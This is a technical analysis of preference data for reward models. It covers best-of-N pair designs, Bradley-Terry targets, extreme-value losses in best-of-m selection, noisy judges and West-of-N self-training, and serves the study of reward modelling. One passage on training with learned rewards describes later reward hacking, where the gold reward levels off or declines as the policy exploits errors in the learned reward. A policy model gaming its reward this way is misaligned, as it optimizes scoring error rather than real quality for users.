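The loss from wasted optimization depends on how much better the best responses are. To estimate this loss, assume that a reward model ranks responses correctly up to quantile 1 − 1/N and at random above it. An error of about 1 unit would have roughly this effect. When m is much larger than N, best-of-m selection returns a random response from the top 1/N of the base distribution. The loss is the difference between the true best of m and the average response in that top 1/N.

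The table below gives the results for N = 16 and m = 1,024. The last column is the improvement that selection still achieves over an average response, as a share of the possible improvement.

| Latent reward | Average of the top 1/16 | True best of 1,024 | Loss | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 94% |
| Normal, σ = 1 | 1.97 | 3.25 | 1.28 | 61% |
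| Exponential | 3.77 | 7.51 | 3.74 | 43% |
| Power law, P(r* > t) = t^(−3) for t ≥ 1 | 3.78 | 13.65 | 9.87 | 19% |

In each row, a perfect reward model would need 22 to 31 draws to match the average of the top 1/16, and the remaining thousand or so draws add nothing.

Extreme value theory gives a general formula. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review the standard approximation for high quantiles. Above a high threshold, a distribution's tail depends on a scale c and a shape γ, where γ is positive in the Fréchet domain, zero in the Gumbel domain and negative in the Weibull domain. Placing the threshold at quantile 1 − 1/N, the approximation says that the level at quantile 1 − 1/m is higher by

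c · ((m/N)^γ − 1) / γ

For γ = 0, this becomes c · log(m/N). The expected loss follows by replacing the level at 1 − 1/m with the mean of the maximum and subtracting the mean of the top 1/N, which lies c/(1 − γ) above the threshold:

loss = c · { [Γ(1 − γ) · (m/N)^γ − 1] / γ − 1/(1 − γ) }

Here Γ is the gamma function, and γ must be below 1 for the means to be finite. For γ = 0, the loss is c · (log(m/N) − 0.42).

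The loss therefore grows as a power of m/N in the Fréchet domain and as the logarithm of m/N in the Gumbel domain when c is fixed. In the Weibull domain it levels off. For example, for the uniform reward with N = 16, it never exceeds 1/32, however large m is.

The formula reproduces the table's figures for the uniform, exponential and power-law rewards. It is less accurate for the normal reward because convergence to the Gumbel limit is slow. With γ = 0 and c = 0.43, it gives 1.62σ instead of 1.28σ. The leading term σ√(2 log m), which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to bound what any selection rule can achieve, is more accurate here. It gives 1.37σ, the difference between its values at m = 1,024 and m = N = 16.

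A more accurate reward model moves the random region higher. If s = 0.1, the model can distinguish responses up to about the top 1/150, so 150 replaces N in the calculation. The loss at m = 1,024 falls to 0.002 for the uniform reward, 0.45σ for the normal, 1.5 for the exponential and 5.7 for the power law. Under the power law, the loss is still nearly half of the possible gain.

### Rejecting the worst of N leaves no optimum

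The independent design that rejects the worst of a separate N samples avoids the flat top, since its target, (N − 1) log (F/(1 − F)), rises without limit. But KL-penalized training on this target has no solution for ordinary values of β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) states that a solution exists only if the average of exp(r/β) over the base distribution is finite. A reward with an upper limit always meets this condition, so training on the fresh-draw target does have a solution.

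For the worst-of-N target, the average is the integral of (F/(1 − F))^((N−1)/β) over F from 0 to 1. It is finite only if the exponent is below 1, so β must exceed N − 1, which is 15 for N = 16 and 3 for N = 4. The Japanese *LLM-jp-4* recipe also rejects the worst response, but takes it from the same four draws. Its β of 0.5 is far below either limit.

If β is less than N − 1, the objective has no maximum. A policy that returns the best of m samples has an average reward that grows like (N − 1) log m and a divergence penalty that grows like β log m. The objective therefore grows like (N − 1 − β) log m, which has no upper bound as m increases.

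Real language models can produce only finitely many responses of limited length, so an optimal policy exists. But when β is small, this policy puts nearly all its probability on the few highest-ranked responses to each prompt, and the KL penalty no longer keeps it close to the base distribution.

In practice, the data contain too few reversals to determine the scale of the learned scores. The same β can therefore produce very different amounts of optimization for two reward models trained on the same pairs.

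### Flat rewards slow training

Best-of-m selection depends only on how the reward ranks the samples, so if the ranking has no errors, the size of the reward differences doesn't matter. It does matter in training by policy gradient, the usual reinforcement learning method for language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that small differences slow this training, however accurate the ranking.

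Razin and colleagues use reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's responses to a prompt. For models that choose tokens through a softmax, such as language models, low variance means a small gradient. They show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the average of any reward, including the latent reward, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the initial variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

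For the best-vs-independent target, the problem appears late in training. The variance over the base distribution is (N − 1)², or 225 for N = 16, and nearly all of it comes from differences between poor and good responses. The variance falls to 0.88 after optimization to the best of 16, and to 0.01 at the best of 151. If training restarted at each of these two points, the minimum time would be about 4.5 times longer from the best of 151 than from the best of 16. An exponential latent reward would not flatten like this, because the standard deviation of its maximum stays near 1.28 however large m is.

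The theorem assumes rewards in a bounded interval, so it would apply exactly only if the target had a floor. It also gives only a lower limit on training time, so training could take longer.

Razin and colleagues tested the effect by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward model, which stands in for the latent reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the differences in the gold reward while keeping its ranking. They applied the same kind of normalization to all six.

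The sixth model ranked every pair correctly but had the lowest variance, 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training with it raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did. After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in gold reward was 0.83. For accuracy on the policy's own responses, it was −0.28. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to show the effect.

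For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on learned rewards, and it could decline. A steep reward therefore speeds up early progress without preventing later hacking. For a reward learned from the best of N, slow training near the top may limit hacking, since the policy is less able to reach the region where error decides the ranking.

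### Extrapolation by real networks

These calculations add an error of a chosen size to the population target. A trained network has limited capacity and data, and its errors above the best-of-N level depend partly on how it extrapolates and may not be random or independent.

Research on simpler networks has found two kinds of behaviour outside the range of the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs and block negative ones, approaches a straight line there. Experiments found the same behaviour in deeper networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of a network with GELU, a smoother unit common in language models, diverged on both sides of the training range. By contrast, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that predictions often move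 towards a constant as inputs get further from the training data. The constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input.

A reward model that extended an upward linear trend to unfamiliar responses would give some of them very high scores, and optimization would favour those. If scores drifted towards a middling constant instead, optimization would move away from unfamiliar responses, including any that were really better.

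Both patterns concern distance from the training inputs, which is not the same as quality. A response at the 99.99th percentile may look much like one at the 95th, except that it gets one more step of reasoning right. A strange response can be far from the training inputs and also bad.

All statistical methods for regression beyond the observed range need assumptions about what happens there because, as Engelke and colleagues explain, a flexible model has no information where there are no data. For example, if a drug has been tested only at doses up to 20 mg, predicting its effect at 25 mg requires strong assumptions that the data cannot verify (Bodik, 2024, *Extreme Treatment Effect*).

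*Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) gives a guarantee under one set of assumptions. The method transforms the predictor and the outcome so that both follow the same standard distribution. It then assumes that the relationship between them becomes nearly linear at the edge of the data, an assumption that extreme value theory supports for many models with additive noise. Under these conditions, the relative error vanishes over a range that extends beyond the training data. How far it extends depends on the sample size and on how quickly the tails approach their limiting form. If the tails are exactly exponential or power-law, the tail extrapolation that the method relies on has no such limit.

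Applying this to a reward model would require a numerical outcome and a predictor whose large values correspond to high quality. Best-of-N pairs provide neither, and they cannot determine the tail shape γ that the extrapolation depends on. Numerical scores from a judge would provide some of this information, but a scale from 1 to 10 is itself bounded, so a tail fitted to such scores could look bounded even if the latent reward were not.

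## Rejected responses taken from the same N draws

When the rejected response is drawn independently of the N samples, it is sometimes better than the chosen one, and the frequency of these reversals determines the size of the gaps in the learned reward. Developers usually take both responses from the same N draws instead, pairing the best with either a random one or the worst. If the judge makes no mistakes, the rejected response in such a pair is never better, because the chosen response beat all the other draws.

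### Why no finite target exists

Pukdee and colleagues show that in both designs the Bradley-Terry loss becomes the average, over the pairs that the design produces, of

log(1 + exp(−[r(better) − r(worse)]))

Best-vs-random and best-vs-worst differ only in how often each pair appears. With either, if a reward function ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss. A gap of 2 becomes a gap of 4, for example, and the loss on that pair falls from 0.13 to 0.018. Doubling again lowers it to 0.0003. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite reward function minimizes it.

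Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) with the exact condition for the Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood estimate to be finite. However one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Bong and Rinaldo prove that when outcomes are random in the way the model assumes, enough comparisons on a connected set of items will very probably satisfy this condition. If an accurate judge labels pairs from the same N draws, however, more comparisons don't help, because no response below a given quality level ever beats one above it.

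The data therefore determine the order of the responses but not the spacing of their scores. A reward proportional to r* and a reward proportional to log F both bring the loss to zero when multiplied by a large enough factor. The log N ceiling disappears along with the reversals that produced it. The spacing the model learns depends on the network and its training.

Limiting the range of the scores makes the solution finite, but it flattens the top completely. Suppose that N = 2 and that a reward model can assign any scores spanning at most R units. A response near the top wins almost all its pairs, so the loss pushes its score to the maximum, even though this ties it with better responses. At the lower edge of the tied band, the upward push from the pairs a response wins balances the downward push from the few it loses. This balance makes the band's share of all responses equal to the average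 of 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is a response's distance below the maximum score. By symmetry d averages R/2, and because the function is convex, the share is at least

1 / (1 + exp(R/2))

At least the top 7.6% of responses therefore tie when R = 5, and at least the top 0.7% when R = 10. For best-vs-random pairs with N = 16 and R = 5, a similar calculation shows that at least the top 1.2% tie. These figures come from a short derivation, not a published theorem. Trained networks usually have softer limits, such as early stopping, so their scores may not tie exactly.

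### How close the designs are to the independent ones

For continuous rewards, best-vs-random is exactly the best-vs-independent design with the reversed pairs deleted and the others reweighted by 1/F, where F is the chosen response's quantile. The density of pairs with any given lower-ranked rejected response is N · F^(N−2), compared with N · F^(N−1) in the independent design. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of pairs under the two designs, is 1/(N + 1), or 20% for N = 4 and 5.9% for N = 16.

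This small difference contains all the reversals, so deleting it turns a finite target into an infinite one. Pukdee and colleagues restore the connection by restricting the reward functions. They assume that all scores lie between −B and B, and that the class is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. They compare the best fit to best-vs-random pairs with the best fit to best-vs-independent pairs. Over the best-vs-random training pairs, the mean squared difference between the two fits' margins (the gaps in score) is at most

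c / (N − 1)

where c depends on B. For best-vs-worst, the corresponding comparison is with the design that rejects the worst of a separate N, and the bound is c · ρ^N for some ρ below 1.

The proof uses the limit on scores to cap the loss on any pair at log(1 + exp(2B)), so two designs that produce nearly the same pairs also give nearly the same average loss. The limit also keeps the curvature of the loss above a positive minimum, so two fits with nearly equal losses must have similar margins. Without it, the curvature at a gap Δ, which is the product of the two preference probabilities, would go to zero as Δ grows. Convexity of the function class ensures that the loss cannot fall when moving from the best fit towards another function in the class. A linear layer on fixed features, with bounded weights, meets this assumption, but a neural network with all its layers trained generally does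 not.

The constant grows quickly with B. Working through the proof with B = 5 gives a bound of at least 3.5 million/(N − 1), but the squared difference cannot exceed 400, so the theorem is uninformative until N reaches about 9,000. With B = 1 it becomes informative at about N = 22, but such a class cannot represent the independent target, which rises by more than 10 units from the median to the ceiling when N = 16. The theorem compares two restricted fits, and both can be far from that target.

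The exponential rate for best-vs-worst is fast only when the best and worst possible responses are both fairly likely. In the proof, the rate is ρ^N, where ρ is 1 minus the probability of the best or the worst possible response, whichever is less likely. With 16 equally likely responses, ρ is 15/16, and ρ^N is 0.016 at N = 64. If the best possible response to a prompt has probability one in a billion, ρ^N stays close to 1 for any practical N.

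For continuous rewards, *On the Rate at which the Sample Extremes Become Independent* (Falk and Kohne, 1986) computes exact rates at which the largest and smallest draws of one sample become independent. Expanding their joint density and the product of their marginal densities for large N gives a total variation distance of about 0.27/N, or 1.7% for N = 16. Pairs taken from one sample are thus already similar to pairs taken from two independent samples at practical sample sizes, although the distance does not shrink exponentially.

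### Evidence about the top 1%

Averages over training pairs give little weight to comparisons between excellent responses, where the designs differ a great deal. The table shows the expected number of times responses near the top are chosen and rejected in 61,000 pairs, with N = 16 and an accurate judge. The chosen column is the same for all three designs.

| Quantile of response | Chosen | Rejected, independent draw | Rejected, random other draw | Rejected, worst draw |
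|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 970 | 61 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rest of top 1% | 8,090 | 549 | 46 | 0 |

Under the independent design, both groups lose about 6% of their pairs, so ranking them takes hundreds of thousands of pairs. Under best-vs-random, the top group loses about 1 pair in 2,000 and the other group about 1 in 180. In 1,000 pairs, the top group would lose 0.5 on average, compared with five or six if it lost as often as the other group, so even a count this low is informative. Removing the reversals loses information about the size of the gaps but makes the ranking clearer.

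Direct comparisons show the same effect. About 17 of the 61,000 independent pairs compare a response from the top 0.1% with one from the rest of the top 1%, and the worse response wins about 8 of them. Of these 17, best-vs-random keeps only the 9 in which the better response wins. Nine pairs are still very few for a model to learn from the text what makes a response better.

There is less evidence at N = 4, the setting of UltraFeedback Binarized, where only about 12 of 61,000 best-vs-random pairs would have both responses in the top 1%. Best-vs-worst pairs provide practically none at either sample size, because all N draws would have to be in the top 1%. A model trained on best-vs-worst pairs can rank excellent responses only by extrapolating from comparisons with poor ones.

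### Margins and connectivity

The choice of N also affects how many pairs it takes to train a reward model. Pukdee and colleagues analyse this effect for the independent designs in terms of margin and connectivity.

For best-vs-independent pairs, the target's margin between a response at quantile F and a worse one at quantile F′ is

N · log(F/F′) + a term that stays bounded as N grows

A larger N widens every margin, so the model can make larger errors without reversing the order. Each additional draw adds 0.68 to the margin between the median and the 99th percentile, but only 0.009 to the margin between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles.

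Connectivity measures how well the training pairs tie the responses together. Take two reward functions f and g from the class the model can represent. Compute the mean squared difference between their margins on the training pairs, and divide it by the same quantity on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take:

λ = minimum over f, g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²]

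If λ = 0.01, there are two reward functions whose mean squared disagreement is 100 times larger on the test pairs than on the training pairs, so training does little to distinguish them.

The training pairs form a graph in which each point is a response and each line joins two responses that were paired. If the set of possible responses is finite, the chosen response is increasingly often the best one as N grows. The best-vs-independent graph therefore approaches a star, with the best response joined to all the others. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate N draws, the graph approaches a single line between the best and worst responses.

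The single line is much more damaging than the star. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) that, for d items and n comparisons, a star achieves a squared error of order d²/n. This is the best possible rate, and the same as comparing all pairs equally often. A line, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, has a squared error of at least order d³/n in the worst case. If the graph is disconnected, the scores are not identifiable. These results assume a known limit on the size of the scores, and the error grows without bound as that limit increases.

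A star-shaped comparison graph works because a Bradley-Terry model can infer each item's score from how often it beats the centre. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that a connected graph is enough for models of this kind but not for more general ranking models. Inferring scores this way requires random outcomes, but in best-vs-random pairs the best response always wins. Even if it is paired with every other response, the data contain nothing about the order of the rest.

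Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on best-vs-independent connectivity that shrinks exponentially, as the N-th power of the smallest response probability. Their upper bound has one term that shrinks exponentially and another that stays fixed, so the two bounds allow an exponential fall but don't prove one. With 16 equally likely responses, a model that can score each one separately, and test pairs drawn uniformly, the connectivity of the star is 1/2, compared with 1 for training on all pairs equally. Under the same assumptions, connectivity does fall exponentially when the rejected response is the worst of a separate N draws, because middling responses drop out of the data and two reward functions that differ only on one of them become indistinguishable.

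A large N also makes comparisons less informative by widening the margins between responses. Bong and Rinaldo weight each comparison by its Fisher information, which measures how much an outcome reveals about the scores. For a Bradley-Terry pair, this is the product of the two preference probabilities. Suppose there are 16 equally likely responses, and the best is compared with the one ranked eighth from the bottom. With N = 2, the lower one wins about a third of their pairs and the information is 0.22. With N = 8, it wins 1 in 158 and the information is 0.006, so each comparison provides 35 times less information about the size of the gap.

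Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity on real data in their earlier general paper. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on SHP, a dataset of ranked forum answers, had the highest connectivity (0.0015) but the smallest margins, and its accuracy was 78.4%. Training on UltraFeedback gave lower connectivity (0.0009), larger margins and 82.2% accuracy. Two datasets focused largely on safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had large margins, the lowest connectivity and accuracies of 74% to 75%. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin size from those of other differences, such as how closely the training prompts match the test prompts.

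### The accuracy bound

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. For best-vs-independent data, with high probability and for any threshold k > 0,

accuracy ≥ P_test(|log(F/F′)| ≥ k + M/N) − D · C(n) / (N² k² λ)

The first term is the share of test pairs whose margin per draw exceeds k, which makes them easy enough to rank. The small correction M/N covers the bounded part of the margin. The second term limits the share of those pairs that estimation error could reverse. C(n) measures how flexible the class of reward functions is relative to the n training pairs and shrinks as n grows, and D is a constant. The squared margin, N²k², appears in the denominator because an error smaller than the margin cannot reverse a pair.

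When n is small, the second term is large, and the factor N² makes a larger N attractive. When there are many pairs, that term is already small, so widening the margins helps less.

The formula makes a large N look better than it is, because C(n) also depends on B. The theorem requires the class to contain the target, whose range grows in proportion to N, so B must grow with N too. C(n) includes the inverse of the minimum curvature, and this inverse grows roughly as exp(2B). For N = 16, the distance from the median to the ceiling alone pushes the minimum curvature below 0.00004. Its inverse is then above 25,000, which outweighs the gain from N² = 256.

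The bound is also weak near the top. A pair of responses at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles counts as easy enough only if k is below 0.009. For a pair at the median and the 99th percentile, k can be as high as 0.68. The squared error that the bound allows is therefore about 5,700 times smaller for the first pair.

### Experiments on the choice of N

The synthetic experiment that favoured N = 2 from 8,192 pairs upward used independent rejected responses and only 16 possible responses per prompt. Its test pairs were drawn uniformly from those 16, so almost a quarter had both responses in the lower half. Such pairs made up about 12% of the training data for N = 2 but only 0.2% for N = 8. With 131,072 training pairs in total, N = 8 supplied only about 15 such pairs per prompt for ranking the lower eight responses. This shortage helps explain why N = 2 beat N = 8 at that size.

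Pukdee and colleagues then tested best-vs-random and best-vs-worst on real text. They generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and used Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, as the gold reward model to pick the best and worst. Each reward model they trained was a linear layer on top of a frozen copy of the Llama model.

With few pairs, a larger N again gave higher accuracy, and best-vs-worst outperformed best-vs-random, but these differences mostly disappeared with many pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but needed twice as many responses (32,768 versus 16,384). Three other base models showed broadly the same pattern, with more variation when there were few pairs.

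Unlike in the synthetic experiment, N = 2 never overtook larger values of N. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs do not cover the range of responses uniformly. The linear layer may also contribute, because it has one weight per feature and no separate score for each response. A comparison between a good and a poor response can therefore help rank middling ones that share those features. The same-sample pairs also contain no reversals, whereas about a third of the synthetic pairs with N = 2 were reversed.

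Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. Whether a large N saves labels depends on what counts as a label. Finding the best of N responses in a tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one response. The paper gives the number as about log₂ N, which is the number of rounds. If each comparison counts as a label, the 2,048 pairs with N = 16 require 30,720 labels and the 8,192 pairs with N = 2 require 8,192. A large N saves human effort when a person can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as with images. For long written answers, picking the best of 16 may take more effort than labelling four ordinary pairs.

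### Changing which responses the model draws

The base distribution also affects the margins. Pukdee and colleagues call the share of responses that fall between two others in quality their between-mass, F − F′, and recommend increasing it between the kinds of responses the reward model must distinguish. Strictly, the margin depends on the ratio F/F′. A between-mass of 0.1 adds 0.69 per draw to the margin between quantiles 0.1 and 0.2, but only 0.11 between 0.9 and 1. Near the top, log(F/F′) is close to F − F′, so the rule is accurate there.

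They tested the principle on three datasets, each with 512 best-vs-random pairs and N = 4. For each prompt they picked a band covering 30 percentile points of the gold score. To add responses from the band, they kept every draw inside it and 20% of the draws outside, which raised the band's share from 30% to 68%. To remove them, they kept 20% of the draws inside and every draw outside, which lowered the share to about 8%.

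- **PKU-SafeRLHF**, a safety dataset, improved most when they added low-scoring responses. Adding high-scoring ones reduced accuracy substantially. This fits the prediction that mediocre responses help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.
- **GSM8K**, a set of school mathematics problems, improved when they removed middle-scoring responses and got worse when they added high-scoring ones. The test paired a correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one.
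- **UltraFeedback** lost accuracy when they added responses from several middle and high bands, and gained when they removed responses from the same region.

Pukdee and colleagues explain the GSM8K result by noting that the base model was already strong. Its responses clustered around a gold score of 25, close to the average for correct test answers, while incorrect test answers averaged about 15. Removing middle-scoring responses therefore left relatively more in the gap between 15 and 25, even though the general advice for reasoning, to generate many nearly correct solutions, seems to favour the middle of the range. Pukdee and colleagues also discarded test pairs in which the correct answer did not outscore the incorrect one by at least 2 points, so the test excludes cases where the gold reward model ranked the incorrect answer higher.

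Adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy on all three tests, but it also gives the reward model more evidence about the highest-scoring responses. When the top 30% of responses make up 68% of the draws, the share of draws between the original 99th and 99.9th percentiles rises from 0.9% to 2.0%. With N = 4, the number of pairs in which both responses belong to the original top 1% rises from 12 to 62 in a dataset of 61,000 pairs. Tests made of ordinary pairs could not detect an improvement among these top responses.

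Testing on random pairs of responses from the base distribution could not detect a failure in the upper tail either. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly up to the 99th percentile and at random above it. Its accuracy on random pairs is 99.995%. If the latent reward is normal, the best of 1,024 responses chosen by this model has an average reward 2.67σ above the mean, compared with 3.25σ for a perfect model. A perfect model would need about 160 draws to match 2.67σ. Pukdee and colleagues study only the reward model's accuracy and leave open how N and the base distribution affect a policy trained on it.

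## Pairs picked by an imperfect judge

The targets derived so far assume a judge that always picks the response with the highest latent reward. Real judges make mistakes, which lower the quality of the chosen responses. If the mistakes are random, they also help show how much responses differ in latent reward, because a judge confuses two nearly equal responses more often than two very different ones.

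The results below for noisy judges are short derivations from older theorems about choice, not published theorems about reward models.

### Random utility and Gumbel noise

A random utility model describes an inconsistent chooser. The judge forms an impression of each response, equal to its latent reward plus an independent random error, and picks the response with the highest impression. Suppose the error is τG, where τ is the noise scale and G follows the standard Gumbel law, exp(−e^(−x)). The chance of picking response i from a batch is then

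P(i) = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_N), with w_i = exp(r*_i/τ)

This rule is called a softmax. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves it by converting impressions into waiting times. If G is Gumbel, e^(−G) is exponentially distributed, so picking the response with the highest impression is equivalent to picking the one with the shortest wait, where response i's wait is exponential with rate w_i. The chance that response i has the shortest wait is w_i divided by the sum of all the rates.

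The softmax satisfies the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, under which the odds of picking A over B do not depend on which other options are present. With only two options, other noise distributions can produce the same choice probabilities as Gumbel noise. Yellott proves that if the errors are independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel noise can produce them with three or more options. The economist Daniel McFadden had published a similar proof in 1974, under an extra assumption.

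Extreme value theory gives one reason to expect Gumbel noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the argument to Thompson and Singh (1967), who treated an impression as the combined effect of many small stimuli. The noise is approximately normal if the impression is the average of these stimuli. If the impression is the strongest stimulus, the noise follows one of the three extreme value laws, which is the Gumbel for many common stimulus distributions. Nobody has shown that people or language models judge text this way. Assuming Gumbel noise is useful mainly because it gives exact formulas.

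### The target when the rejected response is independent

A response with weight w wins its batch with probability w/(w + S), where S is the total weight of the other N − 1 draws. With an independent rejected response, p⁺/p⁻ is N times the average of this probability. When N is large, S is close to (N − 1)W, where W is the average weight over the base distribution. Hence

r_target ≈ log N − log(1 + (N − 1)W/w)

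For most responses, w is much smaller than (N − 1)W, and the target is approximately r*/τ, the latent reward divided by the noise scale, minus a constant. The learned reward then preserves the relative sizes of differences in latent reward. It flattens only when w approaches (N − 1)W, where the response wins about half its batches and the log N ceiling starts to limit its reward.

The table shows how much the target rises for each additional standard deviation of a normal latent reward, with N = 16 and τ equal to one standard deviation. The Gumbel column for a fresh draw comes from numerical integration, not the large-N approximation.

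| Step in latent reward | Perfect judge, rejecting a fresh draw | Gumbel noise, rejecting a fresh draw | Gumbel noise, rejecting a random other draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 standard deviations | 2.25 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 1 |

The noisy judge makes the target less steep among good responses and much steeper among excellent ones. For example, the gap between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles rises from 0.14 to 0.46.

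The gap between the top 0.1% and the rest of the top 1% is easier to detect with a noisy judge. With a perfect judge and 61,000 pairs, the estimated difference was 0.075, with a standard error of 0.14. With the noisy judge, the difference is about 0.41 and the standard error is still 0.14.

The approximation depends on the tail of the latent reward. If the tail is a power law, W is infinite at every noise scale. The best few draws are then usually so far apart that noise of a fixed size rarely changes the winner, and for large N the target near the top is almost the same as with a perfect judge. Noise therefore does little to correct the flattening in the Fréchet domain, where the flattening is most serious. If the latent reward is normal, W is always finite, but S is close to its average only when N is well above exp(σ²/τ²), which is 2.7 when τ = σ and 55 when τ = σ/2.

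### The target when both responses come from one batch

For best-vs-random pairs the result is simpler and holds for every N. Take a batch that contains both A and B. The judge picks A with probability w_A divided by the batch total and B with probability w_B divided by the same total. Whichever of the two wins, the other has the same chance of being the random rejected response. The odds in favour of A are therefore w_A/w_B in every batch, and the target is exactly

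r_target = r*/τ

With Gumbel noise, the judge sometimes prefers the worse response, which a perfect judge never does, and these reversals occur in exactly the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model requires. The reward model's target is therefore the same as for ordinary comparisons of two responses by the same judge. N affects only how often each pair appears, so there is no log N ceiling.

The drawback is that the order within each pair is less reliable. In the example above, a response at the 99th percentile beats one at the 99.9th in 32% of the pairs that contain both.

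Best-vs-worst pairs don't have this property, because the judge uses the same noisy impressions to pick both the best response and the worst. With N = 3, the odds in favour of the better response lie between w_A/w_B and the square of that ratio, so these pairs exaggerate the differences between responses.

The noise scale τ also affects later optimization. KL-penalized training depends on the reward through r/β, which here equals r*/(τβ). Halving the judge's noise doubles the spread of the learned reward, so the same β allows much stronger optimization. If the judge is more consistent on some prompts, the learned reward has larger gaps between responses to those prompts, even where the differences in quality are the same.

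### Errors that a judge repeats

These results require fresh noise each time the judge sees a response. A panel of people who disagree with one another may come close to this, but a reward model used as a judge does not, because it gives the same response the same score every time.

With a judge of this kind, the formula for a perfect judge applies to the judge's own score. If F_J is a response's quantile on that score, the target for independent rejection is log N + (N − 1) log F_J. This target is again flat at the top, and the learned reward ranks responses as the judge does, so it reproduces the judge's mistakes.

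The new reward model may be unable to reproduce some of the judge's mistakes because it doesn't detect the features that caused them. It averages over responses it can't distinguish, so those mistakes act like random noise. Mistakes that follow a pattern the model can detect, such as a preference for long answers, do not average out. A developer can check for random variation in the judge's choices by having it choose from the same batches several times, but a judge that always makes the same choices may be repeating the same errors.

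### Normal noise

The other standard assumption is normal noise, under which the softmax formula and Luce's axiom no longer hold exactly (*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, 2024). The differences are often small in practice. In simulations with five options, *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) finds that normal and Gumbel noise give closely matching results. But the best-of-N target changes shape. With N = 16, a fresh draw as the rejected response, and noise as large as the spread of the latent reward, the three steps in the table add 1.09, 0.61 and 0.28.

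Normal noise also gives a simple formula for the quality of the chosen response. Let σ_v be the standard deviation of the latent reward and σ_x that of the noise. The judge's impressions have standard deviation √(σ_v² + σ_x²), so the highest of N impressions is on average e_N times that amount above the mean, where e_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. On average, a share σ_v²/(σ_v² + σ_x²) of that excess is real quality and the rest is lucky noise. Multiplying the two gives

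expected latent reward above the mean = e_N · σ_v · σ_v/√(σ_v² + σ_x²)

A perfect judge would achieve e_N · σ_v. Noise therefore reduces the gain by the factor σ_v/√(σ_v² + σ_x²), whatever N is.

For example, suppose N = 16 and the noise has the same standard deviation as the latent reward. The factor is 0.71, and the chosen response averages 1.25σ_v above the mean instead of 1.77σ_v. A perfect judge would need only about six draws to do as well. This noisy judge still ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, so a large loss in best-of-N selection may not be apparent from an ordinary accuracy score.

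If the noise is heavy-tailed and the latent reward is not, the chosen response's expected quality falls back towards the base average as N grows, as it does in best-of-m selection with heavy-tailed error.

### West-of-N: training on a model's picks

In their West-of-N method, Pace and colleagues used a preference model as the judge to pick the best and worst responses for each pair. The method is a form of self-training, in which one model labels new data and another learns from the labels.

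Pace and colleagues used half of a human preference dataset to train a judge that compares two responses at a time. The judge did not have to be a Bradley-Terry model. For prompts from the other half, the language model wrote 64 responses each, and the judge picked the best and worst through an elimination tournament. Pace and colleagues then trained a reward model, which scores single responses, on equal parts human pairs and these best-and-worst pairs.

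They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and on UltraFeedback. The results below are for the Reddit summaries. "Best-of-64 wins" is how often the response that the reward model picked from 64 candidates beat a single response, according to a separately trained rater.

| Training data | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-64 wins |
|---|---|---|
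| Half the human data | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus ordinary pairs labelled by the judge | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-vs-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-vs-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Label errors can explain much of this pattern. The judge agreed with 72.5% of human labels on this dataset. If it ranks random pairs of responses with the same accuracy and its errors are normally distributed, then with N = 64, about 89% of best-vs-random pairs and more than 99% of best-vs-worst pairs would be in the right order. These figures are only illustrative, because human labels contain errors too and the judge's mistakes are not independent noise. But when Pace and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the labels of best-vs-worst pairs, they found that the labels became more accurate as N grew.

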